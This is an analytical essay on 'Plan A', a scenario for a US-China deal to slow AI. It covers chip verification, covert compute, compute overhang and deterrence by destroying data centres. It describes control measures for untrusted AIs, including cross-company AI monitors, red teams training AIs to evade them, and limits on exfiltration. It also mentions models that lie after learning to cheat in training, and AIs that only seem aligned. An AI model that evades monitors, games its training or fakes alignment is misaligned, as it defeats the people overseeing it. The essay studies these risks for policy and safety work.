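Alexander gives several reasons for not going slower. Agreements between rivals tend not to last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A covert project using chips that inspectors had missed could reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous AI, and then neither party to an AI agreement could verify what was happening in the other's country. Alexander also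 argues, though the main text does not, that a longer wait would prolong the world's exposure to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

The slowdown in the story lasts about ten years because two years would leave too little time for alignment research, and the Deal would probably fall apart if it had to last fifty.

### The mid-2030s: a pause at the level of top experts

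By the mid-2030s AI can match a top human expert in practically every profession, a level it would have reached in 2030 without the Deal. The governments then stop raising the ceiling. Alexander dates this second pause to the mid-2030s, while Kokotajlo says mid-2030s at one point in the interview and late 2030s at another. Companies can still make more copies of the AIs they have, and output grows so quickly that governments decide to limit it.

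The authors chose this level because they think people can still control such AIs with fairly ordinary methods. Human experts can judge whether the AIs' work is right, which they could no longer do with a superintelligence. The AIs are also good enough to do research that human scientists might not finish in a decade.

The alignment work starts from the assumption that the AIs can't be trusted yet. Several AIs from different companies monitor everything each AI does. Separate teams train AIs to evade this monitoring, and engineers fix the weaknesses they expose. The connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and guards search people entering or leaving for storage devices.

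Kokotajlo expects researchers to find that the AIs are somewhat misaligned, for instance that they sometimes lie. One likely cause is bad training data. Companies now train models on some programming problems that have no legitimate solution, so a model can score only by cheating. Companies try to remove these problems, but in a race it isn't their top priority. During a long pause, researchers can clean up the data, retrain the model and see what changes. They can also study its inner workings and insist on models that reason in readable text, even if a model that didn't would be, say, five times as efficient.

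Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of this, with enough investment, would produce AIs that are honest and try to do their jobs. Researchers still couldn't prove that these AIs would behave well in situations nobody had thought to test, but the AIs would be trustworthy enough to work on the harder problem of building AI that stays aligned as it becomes much smarter. A billion of them, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in one calendar year. He finds it plausible that they could solve the problem within a few years, perhaps by designing a new kind of AI whose good behaviour they can prove, or by having each generation build a slightly more trustworthy successor.

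All of that thinking is useful only if the first AIs to do it are honest. According to Kokotajlo, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI takeover, expect the plan to fail before it gets this far because officials will approve an AI that only seems aligned. He thinks the likeliest failure is similar, with regulators wrongly approving a dangerous system, probably in the first years of the Deal, before they have gained much experience. But he disagrees with them about how likely this is. One of the side branches shows it happening.

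If the research is going badly, the governments can extend the pause, and Kokotajlo says the group designed the plan with that in mind. This is an advantage over a race, in which anyone who waits could lose. But most of Alexander's reasons for hurrying would still apply. By 2040 a covert project could be close to an intelligence explosion, and the Deal would be eleven years old. Each further year of waiting would be riskier than the one before, so the governments would have to find a way to deal with those risks if they wanted to extend the pause indefinitely.

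### 2040: the handover and superintelligence

In 2040 people trust the AIs enough to give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which is the final say over a few things that could cause a catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still run day-to-day policy in Washington and Beijing. But if one of them tried to seize power or launch missiles for no reason, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse.

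Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, about ten years later than it would have without the Deal. Alexander says the authors put it so soon after the handover only for the sake of the narrative. Waiting is much less dangerous once aligned AIs can prevent wars and stop anyone from cheating on the Deal. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. The authors therefore don't intend the year in the title as a target for governments.

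The authors worried that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would make officials in Washington stop taking the plan seriously, so they moved the discussion to an epilogue and a supplement. The ending disturbed many readers anyway, and part of Kokotajlo thinks the group should have left it out. He also thinks those readers are right to be disturbed, and hopes they will work out what they would like to happen instead. A memo could have stopped at recommending a treaty, but because Plan A is a story about superintelligence, it had to cover what happens once someone builds it.

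### The odds

The authors don't expect the world to follow Plan A. In one of the supplements, each of them gives a rough probability that it will follow the plan or something like it, ranging from about 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks a major deal with China, a serious slowdown and total research transparency are all unlikely, and that transparency is probably the least likely. He was also the group's strongest supporter of transparency. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but he didn't trust the auditors.

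Even if governments adopt the plan, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15%, though he says others would give different numbers. In its summary of the episode, 80,000 Hours compares this to the one-in-six risk of a round of Russian roulette. Taken together, the figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable if governments carry out Plan A really well, but overall he expects that nobody will solve it in time.

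He acknowledges that the estimates are guesses. The 15% is harder to interpret than the chance of adoption because it depends on how difficult alignment turns out to be, which a scenario can't settle. A reader who thinks alignment is easy will expect less danger from Plan A and much less from a race, and may reasonably conclude that the Deal isn't worth the trouble. The authors think every other plan they know of is at least as dangerous, and most are far more dangerous, but they say one alternative, a shutdown of new AI development, might be better.

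### Why publish an unlikely plan

The reason of Kokotajlo's that Alexander remembers best is that Plan A should serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres, retraining workers or cutting safety rules to beat China, people can ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. If not, they can demand something better. They can do this without thinking Plan A is likely or even very good. One contributor to the project, from the organisation Lightcone, said on the AI Futures Project announcement that it was the best plan anyone had written up in such detail, though not the best he had seen.

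It seems useful as a minimum standard, mainly because it makes vague answers harder to get away with. But Plan A isn't necessarily safer than a rival plan that has less detail. A short proposal may leave out a fatal problem, or it may be short because less can go wrong.

The authors also want a plan ready for when governments start looking for one, which is why Alexander cited Milton Friedman. Kokotajlo said that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has transformed things. Politicians have often done the opposite of what they said two years earlier. If he is right, the plan is worth writing even with a 5% to 20% chance of adoption, since a government in a crisis is more likely to choose from plans that already exist.

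That government would probably not follow Plan A step by step. The story's introductory notes quote Dwight D. Eisenhower's line "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if humanity succeeds at all, it will be in a "very janky" way, working things out as it goes. He compared this to a war, which never goes according to plan but which nobody wins without planning. If a crisis came two years early, the story's dates would be wrong, but the four principles and much of the work in the supplements would still be useful.

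Persuading the public to support the plan was a lower priority. When Semafor's columnist suggested that a story about abundance might persuade more people than AI 2027's story about doom, Kokotajlo said the goal had been careful analysis. He expected to annoy a lot of people by framing things clumsily, and hoped that someone savvier would use the ideas to write a more inspiring plan.

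## Verification: a technology the plan needed and did not have

The Deal works only if the United States and China can each check what the other is doing with its chips. The AI Futures Project wanted both countries to pause before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding job in AI research. While writing, the group noticed that much of the technology for checking such a pause didn't exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology and called it "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The group says finding the gap also changed what it wanted governments to do now.

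The authors told this story in a post that promotes scenario scrutiny, so they are hardly neutral. But the change lasted beyond the draft. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo urged people who understand hardware to start building verification devices and said AI companies should set up divisions for the work.

A dated story has to say when the verification technology will be ready. In a memo recommending that the two countries "negotiate a verified pause", verification would look like a clause for the negotiators to draft, and readers could miss the time needed to build it. Alexander says the monitoring devices would take one to two years to get ready. For a treaty in 2029, engineers would have to start in 2027 or 2028, probably before any president had decided to seek one. If they began in December 2026 and took two years, they would finish at about Kokotajlo's median date for full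 automation of AI research.

Plan A could have taken the cruder approach of shutting data centres down. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is no expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would require this, with inspectors and satellites checking compliance. He sees the new tools as the way to turn the data centres back on. An idle data centre is fairly easy to recognise because it uses little power and gives off little heat, but a working one looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Plan A needs better technology because it is meant to let people keep using AI during the slowdown.

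### Finding the chips and watching them

The scheme in Plan A starts with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, including TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make them. The two governments tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to make sure they do. Alexander thinks this part is easy, since it mostly tightens restrictions that already exist.

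The governments then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through the sales records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. The authors estimate that the two methods would find 98.5% of existing chips.

Next, the owners move their chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. The auditors check that the monitoring devices are in place and that nobody has tampered with them. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion data centre, that percentage comes to $10 million to $100 million, a low price for verification if the devices work.

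The devices have to show what the chips are being used for. Plan A would begin by monitoring inference (running a finished model to answer users) and monitor training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into the first stage. Checking that a training run stays below an agreed size is harder, but it would let some training continue. The Deal needs this fairly soon, because its companies start training new models again after about six months, and a system that can only confirm that nobody is training is no use to them then.

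Limiting the speed of connections between racks of chips is one way to obstruct secret training. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to it, while chips that answer users mostly send text. If a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes one byte, a full update would take about 28 hours to leave a rack at 10 megabytes a second. Text would still get through easily. A cheat could compress the updates or send them less often, so the limit would slow training but not prevent it.

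Inspectors can also check work by repeating it. Devices record the data going in and out of the racks, and a separate group of computers reruns a random sample to see whether the results match. If inspectors rerun one job in every thousand, an operator who slips in 5,000 forbidden jobs has less than a 1% chance of avoiding all the checks. A small sample is therefore enough, as long as the forbidden work has to be split into many jobs.

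The harder problem is who supplies the computers that do the checking. The operator may fear that computers supplied by the inspectors will leak its secrets, while the inspectors may fear that computers supplied by the operator will fake the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system meant to avoid digital parts that both sides have to trust. The system relies on repeated recomputation, cross-checks, physical monitoring and simple analogue components that either side can inspect.

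### What existed by late 2026

An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluded that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. By late 2026 engineers had early versions of some parts of a verification system. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot recomputation system for one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. It would be much harder to verify a whole data centre run by a government that wants to cheat. The company recommends that a red team, a group that tries to defeat the system, control the test plan and publish its results, including the bad ones.

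Other researchers are trying to check workloads by measuring the electricity that chips use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current a chip draws with the work its operator has declared. The November study covers both complete reference readings and incomplete or corrupt ones. The second case matters more for a treaty, because the inspected country may supply the readings.

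The field was still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a May meeting on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew over 100 researchers and engineers. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described the engineers working on the technology as a small group. Interest was also growing inside the AI companies. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from their staff calling for international coordination in building such tools. But as of 1 December, David (in Somerville) judged that the tools weren't ready to deploy.

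Larsen and Dean, who helped write Plan A, have since proposed a measure that could start sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) calls for companies to disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors to check the figures, and a cap on the share that goes to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which they would use to set up something more durable, such as Plan A. In a supplement, Dean and Larsen argue that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. An error of that size may be tolerable for one year, but over ten years it would be a serious problem, as the arithmetic for hidden chips suggests.

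### The hidden 1.5%

If inspectors find 98.5% of a country's chips, a covert project could have the other 1.5%, or one sixty-seventh of the total. How long the project would take depends on how much compute speeds up research. A rough assumption is that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a hundred times as many chips make research ten times as fast. The square root of 67 is about 8.2, so a sprint to superintelligence that would take one year with all the country's chips would take about eight years with the hidden ones.

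| Share of chips hidden | Time needed for a one-year sprint |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 years |
| 1.5% | 8 years |
| 6% | 4 years |
| 33% | 1.7 years |

According to Alexander, the authors estimate that a covert project would need somewhat more than a decade. This estimate sets a deadline for the whole plan. Eight years from 2029 is 2037, when the story's governments are still in their long pause. If a covert project needs more than ten years, the governments can just about reach the handover in 2040. The length of the slowdown therefore depends partly on how many chips the inspectors miss.

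The square root is a guess, and small changes to the exponent move the deadline a lot. With an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the hidden project would take about five years, and with 0.6 about twelve. The sprint might also take less than a year. AI 2027 says the step from automated coding to superintelligence could plausibly take as little as ten weeks, and in that case the hidden project would need only about a year and a half.

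The example also assumes that the original sprint would use every chip in the country. In a race, a single company might complete it with far fewer. If a company with a fifth of the country's chips could finish in a year, the hidden project would have about one-thirteenth as many chips as that company and would need less than four years. On the other hand, Plan A's branch about a covert project gives it chips equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100s, when the world has the equivalent of about 200 million. That is only 0.25%, though the share is of the world's chips, not one country's. The authors disagreed about covert projects while writing and remain very uncertain about them, so "more than a decade" is an unreliable basis for a treaty timetable.

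Smuggling gives some idea of how hard the chips would be to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, found that restricted chips were still reaching China, partly through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

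These figures show the limits of sales records, which may lead only to the first buyer. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the lower end, and the Deal's inspectors would have to account for all but 1.5% of the chips. But a third of China's chips would not necessarily stay hidden under the Deal. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres, which China would have to open to inspectors, and 660,000 chips will be only about 0.3% of the 2029 total of 200 million.

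Chips that report their own location would help a little. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which describes a tracking tool from Nvidia, cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That could show that a chip sold in Malaysia is now in China, but it couldn't lead an inspector to the right building. A government running a covert project could also keep its chips from reporting at all.

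### Better algorithms, stolen research and ignored alarms

Counting chips is a good way to limit a covert project only if the project can't learn to do much more with each chip. If better methods doubled the efficiency of training every year, after six years the hidden 1.5% of the country's chips could do about as much as all of them could at the start.

Readers raised this problem as soon as Plan A came out. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement noted that, because the plan holds back algorithms, one easy breakthrough could have a much larger effect than it would otherwise. Another reader thought a small laboratory was unlikely to find such a shortcut, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a covert project would have trouble making the discoveries itself, but it might still use some that others made.

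Plan A's preference for growth through compute makes sense here, because a covert project can copy a method but not a data centre. The plan's rule of total research transparency undermines this advantage, since it requires publishing the methods that companies still discover. The harm stays small only if the limits on algorithmic progress work, and those may be much harder for inspectors to enforce than a limit on chips.

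Publishing research leaves spies with less to steal, but they would still want the trained models. The slow connections out of the data centres make those hard to take. At one kilobit a second, a trillion-parameter model with one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to copy, while a page of notes on a new training method would take less than a minute. Slow connections therefore do little to protect ideas, and they won't be enough for a government that decides a discovery is too dangerous to publish.

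Even if the devices work, officials still have to act on what they find. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 whitesites once a day, and one test in a thousand gives a false alarm. They will get about one false alarm a day, or 3,650 over ten years, so an official who dismisses every alarm will almost always be right.

A real violation would also be awkward to report. The other country would deny it, and an accusation could end the Deal and lead each side to destroy the other's newer data centres. An official who helped negotiate the agreement might prefer to blame the alarm on a faulty sensor. Japan's planners explained away their Midway war game in much the same way. The equilibrium question should therefore cover the inspector and the minister who reads the report, as well as the government that might cheat. Negotiators could make reporting easier by agreeing in advance that any alarm the operator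 can't explain within a few days automatically triggers an inspection, so nobody has to make an accusation to get one.

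## Reversibility: what happens if the slowdown collapses

Even a violation that inspectors catch and report immediately could end the Deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country might ignore its rival's threats or stop sharing its logs, or that the two countries might fall out over something unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan. They would then be racing again, with all the chips they had added since 2029.

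This compute overhang is a side effect of restricting algorithms more than chips. Tom Davidson, who studies how an intelligence explosion might unfold, raised the problem in comments on a draft of Plan A. He makes the full argument in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research nonprofit that works on the transition to advanced AI. In his analogy, a city stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study it. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, counts this among the rarer objections that Plan A tried to answer in advance.

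### How much faster the second race would be

In Plan A, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by roughly 25% to 100% a year until 2040. Davidson calculates that the stock would be about 100 times as large by 2033 and about 10,000 times as large by 2040.

How much faster a renewed race would go depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. If we again assume, as a guess, that research speed rises with the square root of compute, ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. A takeoff (the run from automated AI research to superintelligence) that would have taken twelve months then takes about four. With a hundred times the compute, it takes just over one month. Kokotajlo gives a similar example, in which countries that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Davidson uses a steeper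 estimate, which he attributes to the authors, that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times as fast.

| Growth in compute | Approximate date in Plan A | Twelve-month takeoff, square-root assumption | Twelve-month takeoff, steeper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2031 | 3.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 100 times | 2033 | 1.2 months | 2 weeks |
| 10,000 times | 2040 | 4 days | 14 hours |

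The bottom row is hard to believe. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, extra chips won't produce it sooner. If one month of the original twelve is spent waiting like this, the takeoff in 2040 would last about a month on either estimate, which is far longer than days or hours but still only a twelfth of the original time.

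If the steeper estimate is right, covert projects are also less dangerous, because racing to superintelligence on the hidden 1.5% of chips would take about nineteen years instead of about eight. So anyone who fears the compute overhang because chips matter so much has less reason to fear a secret project with few chips.

Davidson also worries about software. The participating governments decide which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the Deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try, since spreading access is one of the plan's aims. If any of them could finish within a week, each would have a reason to go first, for fear that another would.

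The harm from the overhang depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson concedes that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. But a shortage of compute might have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction might have been only 10%. In that case, the Deal would have supplied the missing compute, and its collapse could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

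### Kill switches and data centres in Mongolia

The authors' answer is the threat of mutually assured compute destruction, a regime that humanity "intentionally enters" in the AI Futures Project scenario.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had earlier described a similar threat, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which a state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. It also suggested building data centres away from cities. Under that proposal, rivals would have to find their own way to sabotage a project, whereas under Plan A each country gives its rival the means of destruction in advance.

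Under one technical method, new American chips would need a regular code from China to keep running, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If the Deal broke down, each government would stop sending codes and the other's chips would stop working. This wouldn't require military force, but somebody might hack the mechanism or find a way around it.

Under the other method, which is crude but harder to fool, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. If Chinese troops moved in on the American sites, Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips to stop China from taking them. The economic damage would be severe, but the attack would be much less likely to start a world war than a missile strike on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington.

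Each country also keeps compute in "cold storage", where its rival can't destroy it. The amount stored is about what the country had before the Deal, so after the destruction both sides would be back at roughly their 2029 level.

According to Kokotajlo, some people think politicians would never put American data centres in Mongolia, while others think politicians would rightly distrust a technical switch and prefer something they could blow up. The authors recommend both the Mongolian data centres and the technical switch, partly because they don't know which will be less unpopular.

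The foreign sites bring more countries into the negotiations. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, doubted that Canadians would welcome Chinese data centres on these terms. He replied that the governments could choose another country. Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might agree in return for part ownership of the data centres or the right to see what happens inside them. But a host country could also seize or destroy the data centres. Kokotajlo thinks negotiations over who gets to destroy which data centres could plausibly fail.

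### Whether anyone would press the button

In a nuclear standoff, each country refrains from attacking because it fears retaliation. Davidson points out that in Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a rival that cheated. If the United States began an intelligence explosion, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or it could keep its own and race.

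Whether the plan is an equilibrium is in doubt here, because retaliating would put China further behind the United States. By Davidson's account of the plan, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Of the compute in cold storage, the United States has 80% and China has 8%. If China retaliated, it would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The Americans might also have already copied out their new model and methods.

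China's leaders would retaliate only if they feared the American project more than losing the data centres. Suppose a disaster would do China 100 units of harm, losing the data centres would do 10, and retaliation would prevent the disaster. China should then retaliate if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%. If its economy later depends so heavily on AI that losing the data centres would do 60 units of harm, the threshold rises to 60%. The threat of retaliation therefore becomes less believable while the overhang grows.

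Retaliation that destroys only data centres is not enough if the cheat still has chip factories, and robots that can quickly build more. Plan A puts both in special economic zones that the rival can destroy, so Davidson expects retaliation would eventually wipe out most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its chip exports, and thinks the pressure against carrying out this threat would be orders of magnitude greater.

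Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and thinks they should be, because otherwise governments would threaten to destroy compute over tariffs. He wants them to settle ordinary disagreements through diplomacy and to destroy compute only to stop something worse.

When Rodriguez pressed him, Kokotajlo described a case in which the threat would fail. A new president is enthusiastic about AI, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and American companies say they see a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments think it will probably be fine, and they are too "chicken" to wreck their economies over a small chance that it won't be. The United States calls their bluff. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be much better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and governments that refuse to retaliate must think the danger is fairly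 low. The second reason is weak, because those governments could be wrong.

A government willing to retaliate might still act too late. Davidson thinks even a few days' delay could be too long, because by then the explosion might be over or the cheat might have flown in troops to defend its data centres. To make such a defence harder, he suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own sites. To speed up detection, Kokotajlo proposes total research transparency. Monthly audits could give a cheat a month to work undetected, whereas public logs would let rival companies and governments see suspicious activity almost immediately. This depends on the logs being accurate, and Davidson worries that a government might tamper with the monitoring, perhaps after setting millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses.

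A third power complicates the threat further. If Europe catches up, the United States could presumably reach only some of Europe's data centres, while China could reach the others. The United States would have to trust China to destroy those, even though China and Europe might be cheating together.

Davidson suggests that hesitation might be avoided by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. A cheat could then no longer count on its rival hesitating. But false alarms would become much more dangerous. In the earlier example, inspectors could investigate each day's false alarm, whereas an automatic system with the same error rate would start destroying data centres within days of being switched on.

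### Disputed evidence, uneven losses and rash leaders

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn criticised the AI Futures Project plan in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and, in the discussion that followed, objected that evidence of danger may be hard to agree on. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other can see one, but experts may disagree for months about whether a new training method is dangerous. 1a3orn compared this to a nuclear standoff in which a panel of quarrelsome experts has to agree on whether anyone has launched a missile.

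Kokotajlo accepts that the danger may be ambiguous. In the interview, he said that open research would at least let a company's rivals and outside scientists argue against the company, so regulators would hear both sides, as a court does. Hearing both sides should lead to better decisions, but it takes time, and Davidson's scenario allows only days. Open research therefore answers 1a3orn's objection for slow, visible disputes, but not for a sudden breakout.

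1a3orn also argues that a country might destroy everyone's compute to get ahead. Suppose the American and Chinese economies are the same size, and losing the data centres would cut American output by 60% and Chinese output by 30%. China's economy would then be 1.75 times as large as America's. An American official who foresaw this would have good reason to oppose the arrangement before it was signed.

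Davidson's figures for cold storage suggest the opposite, since destruction would leave China with only a tenth of America's compute. Both could be right, because China might be ahead in the rest of the economy but behind in a renewed AI race. Its leaders' choice would depend on whether they expected such a race.

The remaining objection is that Chinese leaders might fear a senile or unstable American president would trigger the destruction for no good reason. The prospect of heavy losses deters only leaders who consider the consequences. Governments could require several officials to approve the order, but that would slow a response that may have to come within days.

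Kokotajlo replied to 1a3orn's original article that even a loosely structured deal, with research transparency and compute destruction, would be a significant improvement on the status quo. He also offered to adopt a better structure if someone proposed one. He wrote this before 1a3orn raised the objections about evidence, uneven losses and unstable leaders. His later comments on ambiguity partly address the objection about evidence, but he doesn't answer the other two in his replies.

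### Restricting chips instead

Davidson would rather begin by halting the construction of data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. A collapse would then be less sudden, because new data centres take a long time to build. He also argues that this order is more flexible, because governments can add chips later if they need them, whereas starting with chips would mean having to destroy valuable property to change course.

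Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it. He still prefers growth through compute, mainly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new designs cause more of the alignment risk than larger versions of familiar ones. Safe methods may also be inefficient. If reasoning in readable text took ten times the compute, a world that keeps adding chips could make up the difference within a year or two. Davidson agrees that growth through compute is probably safer as long as the Deal holds, but he is unsure which plan is safer overall. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the Deal is to collapse.

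One reader tested the plan's restrictions on algorithms by writing a short scenario in a comment on the AI Futures Project announcement. In the scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. Academics suspect the model has also become smarter and the paper omits important details. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time the regulator takes up the issue, European and American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody thinks it is worth a diplomatic fight.

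The reader concluded that governments could not slow progress more than about twofold in this way, and had more confidence in their ability to control physical objects such as chips. This limit is a serious problem for reversibility. If algorithms improve slowly while compute grows a hundredfold, the overhang can cause harm even if the slowdown never collapses, and there may never be a single event alarming enough to make anyone destroy a data centre.

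### How long a deal can last

The risk of collapse also determines the plan's pace, because Alexander considers it the biggest danger of going too slowly. This is why he cites the START treaties and the Iran deal. Russia suspended the last of the START treaties, New START, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in February 2026.

Chatham House's *The US and Russia* attributes the 2023 suspension to Russia no longer wanting American inspectors at its facilities. The United States had earlier suspended the INF treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, after years of concern that Russia was violating it. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up obstructed efforts to extend New START. The Deal could face all of these problems,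 because it needs intrusive inspections, any large covert project would break it, and a war or a fast-growing third power could change what its members want.

If the Deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 57% chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, but only about an 8% chance of lasting fifty. At 10% a year, its chance of reaching 2040 would be about 31%. The yearly risk would probably change over time. Countries could leave the nuclear treaties without losing much immediately, while a country that left the Deal might lose its data centres. That threat should hold the Deal together, at least while governments believe it. But the growing overhang would make a successful breakout quicker and more tempting.

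The choice of pace therefore depends on both how likely a collapse is and what it would do. One reader who favoured dismantling the chip supply chain, a form of full shutdown, estimated that countries would need 10 to 20 years to restart the race, long enough to revive the agreement. That would make a long pause much less risky. Another commenter replied that a slow restart would be worth less if people had made little use of AI in the meantime. Plan A accepts a faster and more dangerous restart so that researchers can use the additional compute for alignment before the Deal ends.

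## Agreement between the US and China: motives, disputes and the order of steps

The Deal depends on two rivals, the US and China, both signing it. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, sorted the criticisms of Plan A that didn't simply deny superintelligence was coming. The first two were that America would never do it and that China would never do it. The story assumes that the American president wants the agreement, but China's acceptance is a prediction and needs to be defended.

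### What China would get

Kokotajlo conceded to 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control over AI very seriously and probably think time is on their side. He doesn't expect them to want a deal as long as they hold both views.

Either belief could change. More incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might persuade them that the danger is real, or they might realise that America's larger supply of compute will keep it ahead and that superintelligence is only a few years away. A country that expects to catch up over decades can wait, unless its rival might get superintelligence six months or a year earlier.

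Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complained that the authors don't really know why China would agree. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the status quo is terrible for China and that its leaders will realize this as AI improves. Krier also asked what happens to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the reply to that part of his criticism doesn't mention Taiwan.

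The terms also benefit China, because total research transparency lets Chinese companies read how American companies train their models. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession, though he assumes Chinese spies already get much of the material. In exchange, the United States locks in a lead in compute. He has no strong opinion about the exact trade and expects negotiators to adjust it.

Both countries have to prefer an agreement to racing, and fear of losing can't fully explain why both would. Suppose, as an invented example, that each government values winning the race at 100, an enforced near-tie at 60 and losing at 0. If China has a 20% chance of winning, racing is worth 20 to China and 80 to the United States, so China should sign and the United States should refuse. Now suppose the race might also end in a catastrophe, worth 0 to both. The United States should then sign only if it puts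 the chance of catastrophe above 25%.

Kokotajlo likewise guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. He offers American officials three reasons to sign anyway: people may lose control of AI, a president or chief executive may use it to become a dictator, and frightened rivals may start a war. He thinks an official who rejects two of these might still accept the third.

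### Whether China thinks it is losing

1a3orn, criticising the AI Futures Project plan, estimated that American AI models were perhaps eight months ahead of China's. China leads in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots, electricity and much else. 1a3orn was unsure whether the eight-month lead would grow or shrink, whether such a lead would bring dominance, and whether Chinese leaders would notice if it did. The plan would require China, a confident, rising power, to decide within a few years that it needed one of the most invasive agreements in history.

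Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign but the United States would have more. That is true, but a deal needs both to want it at the same time, so near-parity helps only if both governments recognise it. In the example, if both consider the race even, it is worth 50 to each, and both prefer the tie. If each privately puts its own chances of winning at 70%, both refuse the deal unless they think the risk of catastrophe is above about 14%.

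Friedman objects that the scenario relies on an "awakening" theory of politics, in which Chinese disagreement comes from a lack of information. He thinks China's leaders might understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to an agreement that would expose sensitive research, constrain the military and weaken the Communist Party's control.

China's record on arms control supports him. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. They also argue that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. An agreement that locks in an American lead in compute would fit their description of arms control.

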